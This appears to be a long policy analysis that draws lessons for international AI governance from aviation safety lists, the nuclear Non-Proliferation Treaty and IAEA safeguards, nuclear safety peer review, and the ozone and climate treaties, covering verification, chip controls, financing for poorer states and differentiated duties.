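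The most important difference between aviation and AI may be where the danger starts. Aviation's restrictions mostly fall on countries that operate aircraft, while a few countries build the large ones. If the most dangerous AI comes from the United States or China, excluding poor countries with weak regulation does little to reduce the danger. Excluding a powerful country may not change its behaviour either. The EU has 22 Russian airlines on its air safety list, and ICAO still had an open safety concern about Russia at the end of 2024, but Russia's large domestic market lets its airlines keep flying.

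Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The failure was in a leading state, where the FAA had approved the design. No country could realistically shut American aviation out of the world market, so other regulators grounded the aircraft instead. China did so the day after the second crash, two days before the United States. Regulators could act before anyone had fully explained the crashes because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months. A government worried about an American or Chinese AI model might have no such warning, and few governments could test the model themselves.

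## Nuclear energy, where technology was exchanged for inspection

Aviation regulators rely mostly on a threat, since a country that supervises its airlines badly may lose flights. With nuclear energy, governments instead gave other countries reactors, fuel and training in return for inspections to check that nobody was using them to make bombs. The exchange has lasted about 70 years, long enough to judge whether countries will accept controls on a technology in return for access to it.

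### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States first proposed a much stricter arrangement, the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent, according to research summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

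By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own atomic bombs. That December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. It was meant to improve security by giving states less reason to seek nuclear weapons, according to Brown's *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology and applies "safeguards", checks that civilian facilities and materials stay civilian.

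At first these checks covered only the reactors or materials that a supplier or owner had placed under them. A country could show inspectors an imported reactor and build an uninspected one elsewhere. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, closed this gap for its members, which now number 191. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Three articles contain the bargain:

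- **Article III** requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. It also forbids members to supply such states with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply.
- **Article IV** recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge, with regard for the needs of developing countries.
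- **Article VI** commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The duties differ greatly in precision. Inspectors can check compliance with Article III by measuring nuclear material, but Article IV does not specify how much help states must give, and Article VI sets no date for disarmament. States without nuclear weapons therefore accepted an enforceable duty in return for promises they had no way to enforce.

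The promised help has been modest. The IAEA's fund for technical cooperation relies on voluntary contributions. Its target in recent years has been a little over €90 million annually for about 150 countries and territories, or roughly €600,000 each. That can pay for radiotherapy training or pest control, but not for a reactor.

Most states probably joined the treaty more for security than for technology. A country can more safely give up the bomb if its neighbours do the same and inspectors check them. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), a commentary from a British nuclear policy group, calls this a logic of collective security. The offer of technology made the treaty more attractive, but it does not account for all 191 memberships.

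Access to technology has a clearer effect when a supplier attaches conditions to a particular sale. In 1978 the United States began refusing nuclear exports to countries that didn't accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992. The United Arab Emirates went further in 2009 when it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb, in return for American nuclear cooperation.

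India got better terms by refusing the standard ones. In 2008 the suppliers exempted it from their rule, although it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and kept the rest closed. It had a large market, and the United States wanted it as a partner against China. An emerging AI power with similar advantages might also expect a special deal if it refused the standard one.

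### What inspectors can count

Safeguards work much like an audit of a warehouse. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements and calculate how much material is missing:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors can count the fuel rods at a small reactor, but a large reprocessing plant is harder to check. If it separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

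Accurate accounts of nuclear material are no help if a country hides a whole plant. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. IAEA members then agreed to give the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activities, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as a broad new set of inspection rights and techniques. But these powers are in a separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state can refuse.

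The IAEA has often needed outside help to find cheating. In 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of five security agreements by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024). Inspectors then confirmed violations, and the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme in return for relief from sanctions. IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped complying.

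Inspectors could confirm that Iran was keeping the nuclear deal, but they had no power to make the United States keep it. A state that accepts controls on its AI in return for chips or market access would face the same risk that the United States abandons the deal after an election.

### Reserved seats and secret evidence

Wasil and colleagues explain that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while the agency's full membership elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with a balance between regions. The board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes if everyone votes. The 13 advanced states can't reach that number alone, but together they can block a candidate, because the other members have only 22 votes.

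This arrangement gives the advanced states influence without giving any of them a veto on the board. But the agency can't impose sanctions, so it refers serious cases to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can veto action. An AI agency with the same structure could investigate an American or Chinese company, but the Council could not punish the company if its government objected.

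Intelligence services supply some of the agency's most important evidence. In February 1993, director general Hans Blix showed the board American satellite photographs of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea. The board demanded access, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended that decision a few months later.

The agency has to check such evidence because governments can be wrong or dishonest. In March 2003, two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Secrecy can also be unfair to the accused. Some governments that gave the agency documents about Iran would not let it show them to Iranian officials, who had to answer charges without seeing all the evidence.

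Trager and colleagues want the AI organisation they propose to copy the IAEA's precautions for protecting intelligence. The IAEA's experience suggests that the new organisation would also need its own means of checking tips. If the US government accused a Chinese company of a secret training run, few people in Beijing would be convinced by an organisation that had only American evidence.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

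Many of the skills and materials needed for a civilian nuclear programme are also useful for making weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested whether this was a general pattern, using more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them, even when the help seemed innocent, such as training scientists. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) found a similar link between seeking weapons and receiving IAEA technical aid related to producing and processing nuclear fuel.

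These findings don't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* also found that suppliers chose whom to help in order to strengthen political relationships, with very little evidence that non-proliferation guided their choices. A threatened ally may receive more civilian help and also have more reason to want a bomb.

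*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) disputes the link between nuclear power and proliferation. It compares countries with and without power reactors from 1954 to 2000, counting each country once per year. The numbers of weapons programmes below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Country's power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
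|---|---|---|---|
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The result depends on whether reactors under construction are counted. If they are, countries with reactors were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year. But those countries were also richer and more industrial. After Miller accounted for this, their odds were 1.4 times those of other countries, a difference that chance could easily explain. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

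An odds ratio of 1.4 would still matter if it were real. At a yearly chance of 0.20%, a country has a 5.8% chance of starting a weapons programme within 30 years. Multiplying the yearly odds by 1.4 raises that to about 8.1%. With only 15 weapons programmes in the data, no statistical method can reliably distinguish no effect from an odds ratio somewhat above 1.4.

The evidence on success is just as thin. Of the nine countries that sought weapons and had an energy programme, four got them, compared with three of the eight that sought weapons without one. If North Korea, where foreign companies briefly worked on a power reactor, is counted in the first group, the figures become five of ten and two of seven.

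Miller and Fuhrmann also measured different things. Miller left out research reactors, including the kind that supplied India's plutonium. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Both could therefore be right if training and research equipment help a weapons programme while a large power programme brings enough scrutiny and dependence to offset the help.

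Miller thinks it does, because a power programme gives foreign intelligence agencies buildings to watch and purchases to trace. It also lets suppliers threaten to cut off fuel, since most reactors need fuel that few countries make. When he wrote, 31 countries had working power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the suppliers' group. In the 1970s the United States also stopped or restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

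Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. Foreign training, for example, can give its best scientists a way to leave. That may happen in some countries, but basing policy on it would be risky. In 2009 the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, found that neither the US government nor the IAEA systematically limited technical aid to countries that raised terrorism or proliferation concerns.

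As with nuclear energy, the form of help matters at least as much as the amount in AI. A country that rents a model through an online service depends on its supplier even more than one that imports reactor fuel, because the supplier can cut off access in minutes. Online access could therefore support an agreement for years, but a supplier that publishes a model's weights loses this leverage.

### Why nuclear safety relies on peer review

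Nuclear safety agreements depend more on openness and help, and less on detecting violations, than agreements to stop states from making nuclear weapons. A government may gain from building a weapon in secret, but it has nothing to gain from an accident at its own power station.

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. That September, governments adopted one convention on early notification and another on emergency help. The first requires a state to quickly notify any country that an accident could affect, either directly or through the IAEA, and to say what happened, where and when.

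Countries agreed quickly on the early notification convention because it places no burden on them until they have an accident. It requires a report when radiation may cross a border and could affect safety in another state, though it sets no exact level. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 doesn't yet have even this loose a definition of what to report.

Governments took longer to agree on rules for preventing accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, covers civilian power stations on land. It requires members to review the safety of their plants and to have a regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. About every three years, each government writes a report, answers written questions from the others and defends the report at a meeting. The convention does not provide for inspectors or penalties.

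Governments chose this approach partly because they regarded reactor safety as a national responsibility. Penalties might also have kept out the countries with the most dangerous reactors, or given members a reason to hide faults. Closing a reactor could also be ruinous. Lithuania, for example, got most of its electricity from a single power station with reactors of the same general type as Chernobyl's.

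Peer review can embarrass a government but can't force it to spend money. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Switzerland proposed a binding duty to upgrade old power stations towards the standards for new ones. The United States and other countries opposed it, and in 2015 members settled for a non-binding declaration.

The European Union got more from its future members by making reactor closures a condition of joining and paying much of the cost. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed to close eight old Soviet-designed reactors, and all eight had shut by the end of 2009. The closures show that poorer states will accept an expensive safety measure when the reward is large and others share the cost, though no AI agreement could offer a reward as valuable as EU membership.

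AI needs both kinds of agreement. A developer whose model escapes its control has had an accident, and its government should usually want help. A government that hides a training run to get ahead is acting more like one that secretly builds weapons, and peer review would be useless against it. Even safety help can expose secrets. Hatz cites a study of American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China that found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a high degree of trust.

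### The promise to disarm and the 2026 conference

States without nuclear weapons accuse others of breaking Article VI more often than any other part of the bargain. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which the five recognised nuclear powers can cite in their defence. But most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and the trend has turned. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. BASIC notes that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its weapons and several are building more.

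The treaty was due to run for only 25 years, which gave states without nuclear weapons a chance to demand better terms when it came up for renewal. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. They got 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010, which Gaillot (2026), in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, counts among the treaty's successes. But after 1995 they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers ignored those plans.

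Members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

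The draft had already lost much of its content on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened, including criticism of growing arsenals and references to the urgency of disarmament and to a successor to New START. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments while accusing one another of misconduct. In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, Wan (2026) also thinks that blaming the Iran dispute hides the draft's other shortcomings.

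The treaty's legal duties remain in force. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats, credits the treaty and the wider system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, compared with the nine that exist today. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also describes the record as impressive, but warns that repeated failures make the treaty harder to sustain.

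Countries may stay in a bargain that they think others have broken because they still gain from it. Suppose a state loses 3 by joining the treaty, gains 6 from its neighbours' restraint, and would gain 4 from the promised disarmament. If everyone complies, its net gain is 7. If the nuclear powers keep their weapons, its net gain is still 3, so it complains but stays. The nuclear powers can therefore ignore their promise for a long time, though each failure gives the state less reason to stay if a neighbour starts building a bomb.

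Poorer states negotiating over AI could protect themselves better by asking for computing power or training to be delivered on fixed dates, making their own later duties depend on receiving it, and having the agreement expire unless members renew it. The leading AI states would have less reason to break their promises if the others could let the agreement lapse without anyone having to withdraw.

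### What carries over to AI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was possible partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the treaty. By then each could destroy the other, and the treaty let both keep their arsenals. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers see a benefit in shared restraint.

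The United States and China have some common interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. But China promotes open-weight models, which would give these groups access, and both countries want foreign customers. A bargain that restricted every country except the two leaders would also confirm developing countries' fear of being kept behind permanently. The formal model named after the IAEA has the same difficulty, since it requires the state that is behind to accept second place.

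Physical control carries over better to chips than to models.

| | Material for a bomb | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and radiation | Yes, if they know where the chips are | No, because copies leave the original unchanged |
| Can a holder make more? | Only with large, specialised plants | Only with some of the world's most complex factories | Yes, in minutes and at almost no cost |
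| Can a supplier take it back? | Sometimes | Sometimes | No, once somebody has published it |

If a plant secretly sends away 25 kg of uranium, its stock falls by that amount and its accounts no longer balance. A company that secretly sends away a copy of a model still has the original, so inspectors could audit who had access to the file but could never prove by counting that no other copy exists.

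Chips are a more promising target because they are physical and few companies make the best ones. Mauricio Baker, in a study included in Hatz's review, argues that focusing on chips could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as past nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods in time. But chips don't give off radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material.

The other agreements that Wasil and colleagues studied support the case for inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors into any member state. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a weapons programme in violation of it until defectors revealed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with that convention, partly to protect companies' secrets. American AI companies could raise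 the same objection.

Hatz also lists political differences between the two technologies. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. AI also spreads faster. Only five countries acquired the bomb between the first nuclear test in 1945 and the signing of the treaty in 1968, while the best open-weight AI models now trail the leading closed ones by months.

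## Ozone and climate, where duties differ by wealth

Developing countries got better terms in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, than in the nuclear treaty. They received later deadlines, money for their extra costs, and a way to seek relief if the money fell short. The climate treaties also give poorer countries lighter duties but have achieved far less, so lighter duties alone can't explain why the ozone treaty worked.

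### What the ozone treaty offered developing countries

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later tightened this to a near-total ban, from 1996 for rich countries and from 2010 for developing ones.

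Under Article 5 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol*, a developing country could delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kg of the main CFCs and related gases per person per year. During the delay, it could increase its use up to that limit.

China and India had about 1.9 billion people in 1987. At 0.3 kg of ozone-depleting chemicals per person, they could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of world use at the time. Both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch to substitutes. They had done little damage so far, but they could bargain because of the damage they might do later.

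The Multilateral Fund, which members created that year, covers "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $2 million on new equipment that saved it $500,000 in running costs, the Fund would pay at most $1.5 million. For the gases that members are now reducing, it can also pay for lost profits, displaced workers, patents and training for customs officers, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). A country must report how it used one payment before it gets the next.

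Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the Fund's committee, as IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) explains. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of each group, so neither side can outvote the other.

The treaty also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the money and technology they receive. A country that can't comply because it received too little help may notify the other members, who then can't start proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case. The country still has a duty to comply, but donors must first account for the help they gave.

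By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Payments averaged about $111 million a year, shared among 144 developing countries. Most of the money went to countries that used more of the chemicals, and those that used very little received only about 9% of it. China alone had received 26% by May 1997, the GAO reported in *International Environment*.

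### Trade limits and the chemical companies

Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They also agreed to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of those from non-members. These bans put more pressure on outsiders as membership grew. Suppose a country would gain 5 by continuing to use CFCs but lose 0.1 in trade for every member that restricts trade with it. It would stay outside if there were 20 members, since it would lose 2, but join if there were 80, since it would lose 8.

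A country that refused to sign could still trade normally if the members found from its data that it was following the rules (Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*). An AI agreement could copy this exemption for states willing to meet a safety standard but not to join an organisation led by Washington or Beijing.

Duncan Brack, who studied the trade rules, found that negotiators later disagreed about the rules' main purpose. Some had wanted to get as many countries as possible to join the treaty, while others had mostly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside it.

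The ozone treaty's members also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent at the factory. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible. Trager and colleagues propose a similar ban on goods designed with uncertified AI. The ozone treaty succeeded without such a ban, which is a good reason to leave it out of an AI agreement.

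Chemical companies helped too, once they saw a market for substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted regulation for years, but it backed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The replacements cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. A worldwide ban therefore brought the largest companies new sales, along with new costs.

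One group of replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), doesn't harm the ozone layer but strongly warms the climate. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali to reduce HFCs as well.

### What the treaty achieved

All 198 members have accepted the original Protocol, and 173 had ratified the Kigali Amendment by July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024 (Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026)).

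The later deadlines created an opportunity for smugglers, who in the 1990s carried CFCs from countries that could still make them legally to countries that had banned or heavily taxed them. There was also cheating after the final deadline. Scientists measuring the air noticed a rise in emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, and traced much of it to eastern China, a case that Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman mention in their study of trade agreements and the Protocol. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

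Members have seldom had to punish one another. They first suspended a member's trade rights in November 2025, when they stopped North Korea's trade in one group of gases.

Paying for compliance is getting harder. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million of new money. The treaty's experts had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because the Fund had $335 million left over and several donors thought the estimates were too high. But in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cancelling American funding for the Protocol, although businesses and many Republicans supported the treaty (Schonhardt, 2025, *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol*).

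### From Kyoto's two groups to the Paris pledges

Governments wrote "common but differentiated responsibilities" into the UN climate convention of 1992. Under this principle, every country should help protect the climate, but rich countries should do more because they caused most of the problem and can better afford to act. An annex listed the industrial countries.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 turned that list into a sharp division. Industrial countries accepted binding targets that would together cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012, while developing countries, including China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, accepted no binding targets.

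The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries without also setting them for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada withdrew in 2011. The remaining countries with targets met them as a group, partly because heavy industry in eastern Europe had collapsed. But world carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

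Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge and should strengthen it every five years. Countries face no penalty for missing their targets. These terms brought in almost every country. By 18 November 2026, 167 members had submitted new pledges, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate conference. Rich countries kept a separate duty to provide money.

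| Promise of money for developing countries | Amount | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009: climate finance by 2020 | $100 billion a year | $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022 |
| Baku, 2024: climate finance by 2035 | $300 billion a year | Not yet due |
| Belém, 2025: triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035 | About $120 billion a year | No agreement on the target in 2026 |

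The figures for 2020 and 2022 come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It counts loans at full value, although poor countries must repay them. Oxfam estimated the true value of the 2022 money at no more than $35 billion. The official 2022 total is about 1,000 times what the ozone fund pays out in an average year.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered the government to leave the 1992 climate convention. His administration had already pulled out of a fund for victims of climate disasters and a programme to help countries give up coal, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration withdraws from two major global climate programs*. Like the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal, these withdrawals give other countries reason to doubt long-term promises.

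### The climate conferences of 2025 and 2026

In Belém, Brazil, governments called for more money for adaptation and agreed to create a mechanism to help workers and communities affected by the move to clean energy. More than 80 countries had wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final agreement left it out.

The next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without a main political agreement. The EU, Britain and several countries especially exposed to climate change rejected the final text, which lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Some of the most vulnerable countries sided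 with the EU, so the dispute wasn't simply between rich and poor.

Governments settled 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One keeps a developing-country majority on the board of the Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate damage. About 80 countries also backed a goal to get 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035.

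The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, says the world is heading for about 2.6°C of warming if countries carry out all their pledges, compared with well over 4°C without UN cooperation (Stiell, 2026, *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*). This comparison overstates the treaties' effect, because countries don't always keep their pledges and cheap solar panels would have cut emissions anyway. Still, a weak agreement that includes almost everyone has probably done some good.

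### Why ozone was easier

The biggest difference between the ozone and climate treaties is cost. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. For the Kyoto Protocol, William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the United States would pay $325 billion and gain only $12 billion. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) argues that such calculations largely explain why the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate. Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain resisted on ozone and led on climate, so a general American taste for cooperation does not explain the ozone treaty.

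Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein's article, objects that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that ozone and climate differ too much for a simple comparison. The climate estimate does depend heavily on how much one values people born a century from now. But the ozone benefits were about 65 times the costs, so even a large error would have left the United States with a good reason to act alone.

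Ozone negotiators also dealt with a few large chemical companies, whereas almost every factory, farm and car in the world adds to climate change. Companies could replace the gas in refrigerators without changing how people lived, but in 1987 nobody could replace coal and oil as cheaply. Substitutes have since improved, and Stiell says more than 90% of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than their fossil-fuel equivalents.

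Ozone damage also appeared suddenly. In 1985 British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica each spring, and governments signed the Protocol two years later, before researchers had settled the cause. Rich countries expected many of the resulting skin cancers among their own people. Climate damage, by contrast, has built up over decades, and Sunstein notes that poorer countries are likely to be especially vulnerable to it.

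The climate treaties contain no trade penalty for staying out. The EU has introduced its own charge on the carbon in some imports, which many developing countries attacked in Antalya. A charge that one rich bloc designs by itself is much easier to resent than the ozone treaty's trade limits, which members agreed on together while the Fund helped poorer ones to comply.

### China and the problem of fixed categories

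A division between rich and poor countries can become outdated. Data from the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, show how much has changed since 1990.

| Approximate share of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | 1990 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries listed in the 1992 convention | 66% | 32% |
| China | 11% | 32% |
| Other developing countries | 20% | 33% |
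| International shipping and aviation | 3% | 3% |

China now emits as much as all the listed industrial countries together, and more per person than the EU, but it has no duty to provide climate finance. Chinese officials reply that the United States has emitted more historically. That is true and matters to who should pay, but it is a weaker reason for China to have no limit on its future emissions. China seems to partly accept this, because in 2025 it pledged for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7–10% from their peak by 2035.

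The ozone treaty has outdated categories too. South Korea and Singapore still count as developing countries, and China was one of the developing-country members of the Fund's committee in 2025. This did less harm than under Kyoto because every country eventually had to stop using CFCs, while a developing country under Kyoto could become rich without ever getting a target.

Members handled the problem better in the Kigali Amendment. Most rich countries had to start cutting HFCs in 2019. China and most developing countries had to stop increasing their use in 2024, while India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and a few others have until 2028.

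If an AI treaty copied the country lists in the ozone and climate treaties, China could claim a developing country's lighter duties while its companies trained some of the world's strongest models. It would make more sense to base duties on what companies train or host in a country, and to use income only to decide who pays. China may be open to this, since in September 2025 it said it would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in World Trade Organization talks, though it kept its developing-country status.

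### Safety rules and limits on AI development

A rule requiring companies to test their models resembles the ozone treaty more than a limit on AI development does.

| | AI safety rules | Limits on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Small compared with a frontier company's budget, but large for a country with no regulator | Possibly years of lost growth |
| Producers | Few companies at the frontier, but many people can alter a published model | Few companies now, more as training gets cheaper |
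| Visible harm | Fraud, deepfakes and break-ins have already happened | The catastrophe that would justify a strict limit has not |
| Substitutes | A tested model can replace an untested one | Older models and specialised tools can do only some of the work |
| Trade measures | Buyers can refuse untested services but can't easily stop downloads | Chip controls can slow a country that can't make its own |

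A few rich states could afford to pay for safety rules in every country. The ozone fund's average spending of $111 million a year would employ about 440 specialists at $250,000 each. If an AI fund, like the ozone fund, spent its money where the danger was, most of it would go to countries with large data centres or many skilled developers. Malawi might get little beyond a small office and access to shared experts, and its government could fairly call that a safety programme rather than development aid.

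Giving poorer countries later deadlines would work less well for AI than it did for ozone. A country that kept using CFCs for ten more years added a limited amount of damage to a total that others were reducing. A single company that publishes a dangerous model during a grace period could undo everyone else's precautions. Poorer states could safely have more time to set up incident reporting or rules on bias. But for securing model weights or testing before publication, it would be better to hold every state to the same standard and have richer states pay for it.

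The ozone treaty also lets members keep its technical rules current by tightening the limits on a chemical it already covers without every country ratifying the change. An AI treaty could let members adjust its training threshold in the same way, if a majority of the leading AI states and a majority of the other members agreed.

Limits on AI development could be far more expensive. Emerging and developing economies produce about $45 trillion a year. A limit that reduced their output by 1% would cost them $450 billion a year, which is 1.5 times the climate finance that rich countries promised for 2035 and about 100 times the total that the ozone fund approved between 1991 and 2025. No government has suggested paying compensation on that scale.

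The loss would depend on what the limit covered. A cap on the largest training runs would leave existing models in use, so a hospital in Kenya could keep the tools it had and lose only later improvements. But the cap would first restrict the United States and China, the two leading AI states, so they would need the most persuading. The ozone fund, which compensates poorer countries, offers no method for that. Each of the two would have to believe, as the United States did about ozone, that the limit would do it more good than harm.
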